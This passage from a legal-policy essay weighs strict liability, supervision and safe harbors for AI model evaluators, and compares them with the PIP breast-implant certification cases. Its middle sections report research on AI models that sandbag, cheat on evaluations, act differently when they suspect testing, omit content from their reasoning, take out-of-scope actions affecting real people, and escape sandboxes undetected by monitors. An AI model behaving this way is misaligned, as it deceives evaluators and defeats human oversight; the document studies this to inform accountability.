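Either cap makes the work affordable but removes most of the reason to search, since an evaluator would not spend $100,000 to save $12,000. On these figures, the check would pay for itself only if the cap were at least about $33 million, and a cap that high would bring the expected liability to about $233,000 per job. A cap low enough to keep small evaluators in business is therefore unlikely to make them search much harder.

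Coffee worried that a percentage of a very large loss could bankrupt a gatekeeper. He also expected the few large audit firms to offer little more than the minimum, and managers to prefer a firm with little at stake because such a firm would be easier to talk into risky practices. Partnoy answered that a disclosed percentage would give investors a simple number showing how strongly a gatekeeper stood behind its client. He objected to Coffee's cap mainly because it ignores the size of the harm, so gatekeepers would take too little care over the largest frauds.

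That objection is serious for AI, where the largest losses are the main worry. But Coffee's fear of bankruptcy also applies to AI. If a model caused $1 billion of damage, 5% would be $50 million, which few specialist evaluators could pay.

*A Strict Liability Regime for Rating Agencies*, a later proposal, would cap the liability of credit rating agencies. Agencies could decide how much to stake on their predictions and could opt out of liability entirely, unless regulation relied on their ratings. A similar rule for AI would let voluntary testers opt out but bind the auditors who carry out Illinois's compulsory audits. This is probably the most workable form of strict liability for evaluators, although the evaluator in the invented example would opt out.

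### Who would leave the market

If evaluators can't tell honest developers from deceptive ones, they have to charge everyone for the average risk. In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) warns that the higher price may drive out only law-abiding clients, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose 100 developers buy evaluations, and one of them has a model that hides damaging behavior. The fee rises to $920,000, and 50 of the honest developers decide that a clean report isn't worth that much. The deceptive model is now one of 50 instead of one of 100, so the expected liability per evaluation doubles to $840,000 and the fee rises to $1.34 million. More honest developers leave, and the fee rises again. The developer with the deceptive model stays, because it gains the most from a clean report.

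The market doesn't have to collapse this way. According to Langenbucher, Hamdani described three possible outcomes: honest clients leave while wrongdoers stay, the market unravels, or nothing much changes. Hamdani also accepts that greater liability makes gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, which would catch some wrongdoers.

The third outcome seems most likely for the largest developers. Companies large enough to fall under the Illinois audit duty could easily afford an extra $520,000 and couldn't lawfully skip the audit. Small developers that hire evaluators voluntarily would be much more sensitive to the price.

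Evaluators can reduce the problem by charging more to clients they suspect of deception. Partnoy cites the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which received warnings about a scheme to inflate profits at its client HealthSouth nearly a year before the fraud came to light. Ernst & Young's partners couldn't confirm the scheme, but the warnings were relevant to how much risk the firm was taking on. Coffee's cap would make such pricing harder. If an evaluator charged a developer it suspected an extra $100,000, the evaluator's maximum liability would rise by $1 million.

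Evaluators might also stop offering evaluations. METR doesn't charge for its evaluations, so it has no fee to raise to cover the risk. A nonprofit with modest savings would be reckless to risk a $60 million judgment on a free test. A firm with almost no assets could continue, because it could declare bankruptcy if it lost a large claim. Strict liability could therefore leave the field to careless firms with little to lose, unless the law also required evaluators to carry insurance.

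### Why AI evaluators suit it worse than auditors

Langenbucher argues that the usual objections to strict liability apply with more force to AI gatekeepers than to financial ones. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that both sides know well, whereas AI auditors work with contested terms such as "fairness" and with laws that are new and often vague. This makes the outcome of a lawsuit hard to predict, so insurance is expensive and cautious evaluators may recommend more precautions than are worthwhile. She also thinks the expectation gap is likely to be wider for AI.

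Her most persuasive reason is that an evaluator with limited access to the model and its data usually isn't the party that can avoid the loss most cheaply. Classical economic theory puts liability on the party that can. In the invented example, the developer could inspect the model's internals and delay the release, while the evaluator could do neither.

The point about contested terms is less persuasive for deception. Langenbucher mainly discusses legal compliance checks, such as tests for bias in hiring software. Whether a model planted faults in a customer's code is a fairly ordinary question of fact, even if it is hard to investigate. The weak reputations of new evaluators are arguably a reason for more liability, since little else pushes them to be careful.

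Evaluators don't meet Hamdani's conditions for strict liability either. As Langenbucher summarizes Hamdani, strict liability is the better rule only if gatekeepers can shift the risk at no cost and their liability is still needed, while negligence is best if regulators are perfectly informed. Evaluators can't shift a $60 million risk at no cost. Regulators are far from perfectly informed about AI evaluation, so the case for negligence is incomplete, but under that rule an evaluator that did everything it reasonably could is at least not liable.

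Lawmakers have mostly declined to make auditors strictly liable, even when they had strong reasons to try it. Langenbucher reports that neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors after the accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard. Germany instead raised the limit on what a careless auditor can owe its client and removed the limit for gross negligence. Congress created the PCAOB to supervise auditors and barred them from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit.

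### Supervision before the loss

Langenbucher would similarly regulate AI evaluators before anything goes wrong. Her model is the EU's system of notified bodies, which must pass an official check of their competence, have no economic ties to the product's maker, and avoid consultancy work that could compromise their judgment. She also wants evaluators to publish their general testing methods and issue a short certificate or score for each system. Developers would have something like an audit committee, a group of directors who can hear an evaluator's concerns without the involvement of the managers whose work is being checked. Its members would need to be independent and understand AI, and Langenbucher accepts that such people may be hard to find.

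Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also favor set standards and government oversight of auditors, and would make audits compulsory. Anthropic has proposed a federal framework that includes government funding or a shared pool to pay for evaluators' work, so that they depend less on developers for money (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

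Supervision has a big advantage over lawsuits in deterring careless work, because a regulator doesn't have to wait for a loss. It can inspect an evaluator's records and punish the evaluator for skipping a check, even if the model turned out to be honest. It also doesn't need to prove that the check would have prevented a loss, which the customer in the invented example might fail to prove in court.

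Deception complicates Langenbucher's plan, though. A dishonest developer could use published methods to prepare its model, much as Meta reportedly prepared for regulators' searches. She asks evaluators to publish only general methods, so they could presumably keep the individual tests secret. She concedes that publication might fix standards too early and weaken evaluators' commercial advantage, but she accepts these risks because otherwise outsiders may never find out that an evaluator has failed. A single score is harder to defend because it conveys little about what the evaluator could not see, which may be the most useful part of a report on a model that may detect that it is being tested.

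Supervision also requires a judgment about care, because a regulator deciding whether to suspend an evaluator for incompetence must ask what a competent one would have done. The regulator may answer more consistently than a jury if it employs enough experts, but it will face the same lack of settled practices. And unless it can order compensation, an injured customer gets nothing from its decision.

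### Protecting evaluators who act in good faith

A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Evaluators might want one against companies that object to being tested, and another against readers who relied on a mistaken report.

The case for protecting the testing itself is strong. Farley and Lansang quote an auditor who collects public data from websites and thinks the biggest barrier to this work is "probably legal". The auditor feared that breaking a site's terms of service could be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court refused to read the statute that way for researchers, but Farley and Lansang report that auditors remained worried. Protecting good-faith testing from such claims would encourage more of it and take nothing away from injured customers. The EU's voluntary code already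 asks developers to promise similar protection.

Immunity from readers' claims is more troublesome. It would help small nonprofits keep working and let evaluators publish tentative findings without consulting a lawyer about every sentence, but it would also protect evaluators who were careless in good faith. An evaluator that honestly believed the model's remarks were unimportant would escape liability even if any competent colleague would have investigated them. A narrower immunity could exclude gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Courts would then have to distinguish gross from ordinary carelessness, which would bring back much of the uncertainty the immunity was supposed to remove.

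The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405, the bill that became the state's auditor registration law. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they said that oversight should make auditors "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. They also wanted clear standards by which companies, the public and courts could judge audit reports.

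They were opposing the bill, and they represent businesses that auditors would examine, so they had reasons to demand a lot from auditors. Their argument is still sensible, because a company that gives an auditor its trade secrets and relies on the result will want a remedy if the auditor is careless. On this view, public standards and private liability complement each other, because a court can use the standards to decide what to expect of an auditor.

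### California's 2025 shield for certified AI

The original version of California's SB 813, the best-known recent attempt to replace the negligence test with private certification, would have protected the makers and users of AI but gave evaluators no express immunity. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued for personal injury or property damage caused by a certified system would then have had a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

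The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee feared that companies would stop looking for dangers after certification, and that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

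The bill's only penalty for certifiers was the loss of their designation. The Attorney General could have revoked it if a certified system caused significant harm, without showing that the certifier had been careless. A certifier that did excellent work could therefore have lost its designation because a model fooled it. The original defense didn't specify which defendants could use it, so a certifier sued over an injury might have tried to rely on it too. The presumption of due care that later replaced the defense clearly applied only to developers, and claimants could have rebutted it with evidence.

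The original shield would have left victims of undetected deception much worse off. Normally, someone injured by a deceptive model can still sue its developer after an evaluator wrongly clears it. Under the bill, the mistaken certification would have blocked that claim. A developer that had lied to the certifier might have fallen under the exception for intentional misconduct, but a careless developer whose model deceived both it and the certifier would have been protected.

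The 2025 bill offered near-total immunity in return for a certificate from an organization that could lose only its designation. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) suggest a principle that would rule out this arrangement. They argue that enforcers should go easier on a corporate wrongdoer for using outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency.

### What the customer would recover

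Under full strict liability, the customer in the invented example would not have to prove that the evaluator should have followed up on the model's remarks, or that a follow-up would have worked. The wording of the clean report would be a bigger obstacle, because the evaluator said only that it had found no evidence of misbehavior, which was true. A legislature would have to decide that an evaluator who issues a clean report is vouching for the model itself. Otherwise, evaluators could avoid strict liability by reporting only what they found.

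If the report did count as vouching, the evaluator would owe $60 million even if it had investigated every remark thoroughly. A firm that charges $400,000 for such a job probably couldn't pay that without insurance. With Coffee's cap, the customer would get at most $4 million from the evaluator. With a 5% share, the customer would get at most $3 million from the evaluator, and only if the developer also paid damages. Most of the compensation would have to come from the developer in any case.

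Under public supervision with immunity for good-faith work, the customer would get nothing from the evaluator, because the evaluator was at worst careless. The regulator might suspend the evaluator for ignoring the remarks or leaving them out of its report. The customer would still have its claim against the developer, unless the law also gave the developer protection like that in the 2025 bill.

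A no-fault compensation scheme could fill some of the gap. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes such schemes as a way to pay victims of AI agents quickly without deciding who was to blame. It would make more sense to fund the scheme with a levy on developers than with one on evaluators, since developers decide whether to release a model and earn most of the money from it.

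## Whether hidden misbehavior can be found, and at what cost

The views so far would be easier to judge if anyone knew how often a competent search finds hidden misbehavior. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to hide something and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organizers know what was hidden, so they can count misses and false alarms, which nobody can do for a model already on the market.

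In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a planted objective. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is encouraging evidence that greater access helps auditors, but the study included no models without a planted objective, so it did not test how often auditors would wrongly report one.

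### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added honest models. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. A blue team of three or four people had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging. To win, it had to put both sandbaggers at 90% or higher and every honest model at 50% or lower, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow.

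In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It received no feedback between the phases.

| Model | What it was | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
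|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The team classified one of the five models correctly, then two of five. Coin flips would have done slightly better on average. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models that were sandbagging.

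Most of the false alarms came from reading transcripts and trying prompts. The red team had given some of the honest models odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious, such as switching languages while reasoning. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the auditing team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. That seems a reasonable decision by competent people who had no way to validate the probes.

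The red team was trying hard to win, so detection might be easier in a typical evaluation. In a practice round where the red team made only a token effort, reading transcripts and prompting mostly worked, but the blue team still missed one of the two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours.

### What access and time bought

Permission to train the models made the biggest difference. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of both sandbagging models by training each on a single correct answer to a test question. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

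That hardly matters to an evaluator that only wants to know how capable a model is, because it can train the model, record the higher score and ignore why the first score was low. But in the invented example, the model could already write sound code and deliberately planted faults, so restoring its ability would have revealed nothing. Training it on examples of honest work might even have produced a well-behaved copy, whose behavior would have been poor evidence about the version on sale.

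The blue team also ran out of time before training Yew or training any model on the hacking tasks where Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have caught Oak and reduced the suspicion of Yew, although some false alarms, especially about Baobab, would have been hard to avoid. Taylor and colleagues warn that success after the answers are known is weak evidence of what a team could have done without knowing them.

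Across both phases, the blue team spent 48 person-hours per model, a little over one working week for one person, not counting time spent developing its methods beforehand. That is little labor for a $400,000 fee. The evaluator in the invented example lacked access more than time, since it had less access than the blue team had even in the first phase.

These figures can't give a detection rate for the Hand formula. Catching one of two sandbaggers is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate it. The game is better evidence about false alarms, because it shows that careful people can suspect most of the honest models they examine.

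### Planted behavior and behavior that arises in training

Planted sandbagging may be easier or harder to detect than sandbagging that arises on its own. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it and left no written evidence of it. Models that come to sandbag on their own might write down their plans, which would make them easier to catch, or adapt to the search, which would make them harder to catch. Retraining may also remove planted sandbagging more easily than sandbagging that serves a goal of the model's own. Both sandbagging models started from the same older open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much of the work customers give models.

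The game most closely resembles a case in which a developer deliberately trains a model to fool its evaluators. It applies less directly to a case in which the model deceives both the evaluator and the developer.

Later results with planted behavior are somewhat better. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested the company's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A saboteur that hides is presumably harder to catch. According to a LessWrong digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, researchers gave automated auditors a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and the auditors identified the cause of one planted behavior without seeing any of the training data. This suggests that access to a model's internals can partly replace access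 to the data.

Misbehavior that nobody planted is easy to find, at least when the model doesn't hide it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating on its cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat, and every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't consistently admit it when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so an evaluator can't infer the risk from a model's general ability.

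A more serious case arose in the summer of 2026, when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

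Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that the situation isn't real. An evaluator that dismissed a transcript because "the model thought it was a test" would now have trouble finding an expert to defend that decision.

None of this gives the probability that a model is hiding damaging behavior, since the cases evaluators discover are the ones that didn't stay hidden. Direct searches for hidden sabotage have found little. AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it tested a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models behaved better because they recognized a test. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had earlier found that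 models could sometimes sandbag (strategically underperform) when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they attempted it spontaneously.

### What the 96% figure means

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from AISI's December 2026 work on monitoring, which a Chinese news article describes in detail (凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026)). It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test or changed its behavior as a result.

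Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring behavior. Its investigators used interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal activity, to examine transcripts from an automated audit of the same model. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

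cheema, who writes on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect on behavior was or which way it went. The objection is a good one. A model that suspects a test and double-checks its arithmetic has made a concrete choice, and so has one that puts off planting a fault. An evaluator needs to know which of these it is looking at.

Models also recognize tests without saying so. The tool that translates internal activity into text found signs of unspoken test awareness at rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The tool also gave readings of about 4% on ordinary use, where there was no test to recognize, so a reading of 5% or 6% is barely distinguishable from noise.

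### How much the written reasoning still reveals

The evaluator in the invented example relied heavily on reading the model's reasoning, a method that is becoming less informative. AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can work out without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best previously tested model. A model that can do this could presumably also plan a small deception without writing it down, although AISI measured only mathematics.

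AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less when they knew a monitor was watching.

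In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

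*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's technical report on this work, says that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or that takes a lot of reasoning. The invented sabotage might well be of that kind, because planting faults in a large program and hiding them from its owner is complicated. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own, so a court should be careful with any detection rate measured on last year's models.

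### Reading the model's internals

If models write less down, evaluators will have to inspect their internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team argues that it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for doing this as models reveal less in writing. Lindsey gives this as one reason the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety within about 18 months.

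If the people who build these tools still see a need to improve and evaluate them, an outside evaluator would hardly be careless to avoid basing a conclusion on internal readings alone. But refusing to look at those readings could be careless if the developer had offered access and looking would have taken few resources, since an imperfect check can be worth making alongside others.

### The Hand formula for a deeper search

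Suppose the evaluator in the invented example could have added a deeper search for $300,000. This would be a larger job than the $100,000 follow-up considered earlier, with realistic test settings and some access to the model's internals. Suppose that it exposes hidden behavior 30% of the time, that the loss is again $60 million, and that somebody always fixes a problem once the search has exposed it. If 1% of such models are hiding damaging behavior, the search prevents an expected loss of

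0.01 × 0.3 × $60 million = $180,000

This is less than the search costs, so omitting it isn't negligent. If a warning sign raises the probability to 5%, the search prevents

0.05 × 0.3 × $60 million = $900,000

and omitting it is negligent. The verdict changes at about 1.7%. At the 2% that earlier examples assumed, the search would be worth $360,000 and the evaluator should have done it. No existing evidence can tell a court whether the true figure is 1% or 2%.

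A warning sign must be about five times as common among models that are hiding something as among models that aren't to raise the probability of hidden misbehavior from 1% to 5%. An ordinary remark about being tested does not meet that threshold.

Assuming that somebody always fixes the problem favors the customer. If somebody fixed it only half the time, the search would be worth $90,000 at a 1% probability and $450,000 at 5%, so neither conclusion would change, but the evaluator could now skip the search at 2%. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that testing just before release is often too late anyway, because a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or the developer's internal tests.

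### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

The search will sometimes accuse an honest model. Suppose it does so 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 evaluated models, with 1% hiding something, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding damaging behavior | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 525 | 9,475 | 10,000 |

Only 30 of the 525 alarms are correct, so the chance of concealment after an alarm is 5.7%. A clean result lowers the chance from 1% to 0.74%, which someone who paid $300,000 for the evaluation might consider poor value.

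An alarm is still useful. A 5.7% chance of losing $60 million is an expected loss of $3.4 million, which justifies a lot of further checking. If a second, independent search also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to 27%. But two searches aren't independent if they react to the same harmless habit, and harmless habits misled the blue team in the sandbagging game.

False alarms also add to the cost of searching. If a warning sign has raised the probability of concealment to 5%, and each false alarm delays a sound model at a cost of $2 million, a 5% false-alarm rate adds about $95,000 to the expected cost of the search. The total would be $395,000, and the search would still be worth doing. It wouldn't be if the false-alarm rate were above about 32%. The blue team wrongly suspected two of three honest models even in its better phase. Real evaluators may do much better against models that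 nobody designed to confuse them, but they would need to prove it, and at present they mostly can't.

### The inputs nobody knows

The evaluator's lawyers and the customer's lawyers could each choose defensible numbers and reach opposite results. If one side's expert put the probability of concealment at 0.5% and the detection rate at 10%, the search would be worth $30,000. If the other side's expert put them at 5% and 50%, it would be worth $1.5 million. None of the experiments described here would clearly refute either expert.

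More auditing games, with more models and several blue teams, would give usable detection and false-alarm rates for planted behavior within a year or two. The probability that a commercial model is hiding something will remain uncertain for longer, because measuring it requires reliable detection, which doesn't exist yet. Costs are the easiest to establish, since evaluators can record staff time and computing, but they may rise. AISI notes that looking for cheating already adds work to its evaluations and slows its results, and that fast release schedules could leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks.

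Until the estimates improve, uncertainty will usually help the evaluator, because the customer has to prove carelessness. The exception is a check so cheap that it would be worthwhile under almost any estimates. Rereading the transcripts in which a model mentioned a test might cost $5,000 (another invented figure). With a 1% probability of concealment and a $60 million loss, this would be worthwhile even if it had only a 1% chance of exposing the sabotage. Courts can require checks like that before better estimates are available.

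### Catastrophic losses

A much larger potential loss changes the result. If the hidden behavior could do $1 billion of damage, with the other numbers unchanged, a 1% chance that the model is hiding it would mean the deeper search prevents an expected loss of $3 million, ten times its cost. The search would still cover its cost if only one model in 1,000 were hiding something.

A small chance of a catastrophe can have the same effect. Suppose most deceptive models would cause a $60 million loss but one in 100 would cause a $10 billion loss. The average loss becomes about $159 million, which raises the value of the search at the 1% probability from $180,000 to about $478,000. If the proportion were one in 1,000, the search would be worth only about $210,000, and omitting it would be reasonable again. Nobody knows which proportion is closer to the truth.

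The detection rate may also fall as the possible loss rises. The models that could do the most damage are likely to be the most capable ones, whose written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. If the loss were ten times larger but a search were only a tenth as likely to expose the behavior, the search would have the same value as before.

Taken literally, the formula could justify almost any search if the possible harm is large enough. A one-in-100,000 chance that a model is hiding behavior that would do $1 trillion of damage makes the same search worth $3 million. A court would want some evidence for the one-in-100,000 estimate before it accepted that sum, and it shouldn't accept a probability that an expert chose without evidence.

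## How courts treated a certifier deceived by a manufacturer

Courts have already considered what an inspector owes when the company it inspects prepares for every visit. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. PIP filled many of them with a cheap silicone gel it had never declared. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP throughout without noticing the undeclared gel. When women sued TÜV, German and French courts applied the same European rule to the same fraud and reached opposite results.

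### The fraud and the inspections

TÜV was PIP's notified body. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design file for the implants in March 2004. Its job was to check the design documents and PIP's procedures, so it did not test the implants. The approved design used a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, a French criminal investigation established that PIP had begun using its own gel in October 2002.

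TÜV told PIP when its auditors were coming, and PIP's employees hid the unauthorized gel before the auditors arrived. The employees also removed purchases of that gel from the company's purchasing database. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP gave the auditors extensive documents describing its supposed use of the declared gel.

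But PIP did not alter its records of NuSil purchases. They showed a steep fall from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. If each implant held 300 grams of gel (an invented figure), PIP needed six tonnes that year. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing purchases with production, much as the auditors in *Kingston* could have done with cotton. NuSil could have confirmed how much it had delivered. An unannounced visit might have revealed the substitute gel, since employees hid it only when they knew an audit was coming.

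The French health products agency discovered the fraud when it inspected PIP in March 2010. TÜV later argued in court that rupture reports would not have exposed the fraud much sooner. It said that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured from 2002 to 2007, and that this rate was normal for the industry.

### What the EU court decided in Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in December 2008 and removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients and that regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive on medical devices required.

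In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The directive allowed a notified body to do these things, and several parties argued that it could freely choose whether to.

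The court accepted that notified bodies needed some discretion but required them to be alert and act "with all due diligence". If there was evidence that a device might not comply with the directive, the notified body had to take "all the steps necessary" to find out whether the certificate could stand and whether the manufacturer was following its approved quality system. In some cases, this could make an unannounced visit compulsory. The court did not list what counts as evidence or decide whether TÜV had any.

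This is close to the third view, under which ordinary procedures are enough until a warning sign appears. The court in *Schmitt* also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensating patients to each country's law. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but this did not by itself give patients a right to sue, which supports reading the AI Act's insurance requirement the same way.

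### Germany: no proof of fault

On June 22, 2017, the Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim. The lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious, so the duty to investigate had never arisen.

In February 2020 the same court ruled on a health insurer's suit against TÜV to recover the cost of treating women with PIP implants. It held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, because the German rules on certifying medical devices are partly meant to protect patients. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether TÜV had broken those rules.

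No German claimant seems to have won in the end. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions dismissing claims. It added that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. TÜV says the German courts unanimously found "across all instances" that it had fulfilled its duties, but this leaves out the 2020 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice allowed a claim to proceed.

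### France: ten years of reversals

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in November 2013, holding that it had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance" (Jeanneaud, 2013, *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal*). The court awarded about 1,700 women €3,400 each as an advance on their damages, and TÜV paid €5.8 million. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women would have to repay the money.

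In a separate case in January 2017, the Toulon court again found TÜV liable and ordered it to pay €60 million to more than 20,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In October 2018, the Cour de cassation annulled the 2015 decision in TÜV's favor and sent that case to the appeal court in Paris.

In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence court of appeal reversed its earlier position and upheld TÜV's liability to 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had received the model TÜV certified. Each successful claimant got an advance of €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in total, while medical experts assessed the full harm.

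Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for a limited period, and awarded most successful claimants advances of €3,000 or €6,000. TÜV's lawyer complained to Le Quotidien du Médecin that the ruling contradicted both *Schmitt* and a January 2021 decision by the Versailles appeal court.

The Aix court reasoned that notified bodies owed a duty of vigilance, which was stronger for products already suspected of being risky. It said that for breast implants, this meant checking where the raw materials came from, including by examining the manufacturer's records of materials. That is nearly a duty to search actively, which is hard to reconcile with *Schmitt* unless the earlier suspicions about breast implants in general count as evidence against PIP's implants.

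In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault on narrower grounds. TÜV's auditors had inspected PIP's purchasing department, and some had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The missing gel orders were therefore an obvious anomaly in records the auditors had already checked, and justified an unannounced visit.

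TÜV argued, reasonably, that nobody would compare gel purchases with implant production without already suspecting a problem with the gel. PIP bought eight different gels from NuSil, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one of them, work out how many implants used it, and allow for old stock and canceled orders. This argument would be persuasive if purchases had been 10% too low, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none of the approved gel for a product it was still making.

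In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation (2023) also accepted evidence unrelated to the gel. The auditors had repeatedly found serious problems with sterilization and the handling of complaints, but had played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The court treated these problems as signs that the implants might not comply, rejecting TÜV's objection that they could not justify a surprise search for the wrong silicone. It also upheld the finding that TÜV's French affiliate, which supplied most of the auditors, had grown too close to PIP. The affiliate had also set the notified body's fee.

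The French criminal courts had recognized TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, but the civil courts still held it responsible for its own carelessness.

The Cour de cassation annulled parts of both appeal rulings because the dates from which they held TÜV liable were inconsistent with their findings. The Aix court had made TÜV liable from April 2001, before the fraud began and long before the November 2004 audit at which TÜV should have noticed the missing orders. The Paris court had started liability in September 2006, although it had found that the gel records justified an unannounced visit earlier. The Cour de cassation corrected the Paris court's mistake for only one distributor. Both cases went to the Lyon appeal court, whose decisions the parties could appeal again.

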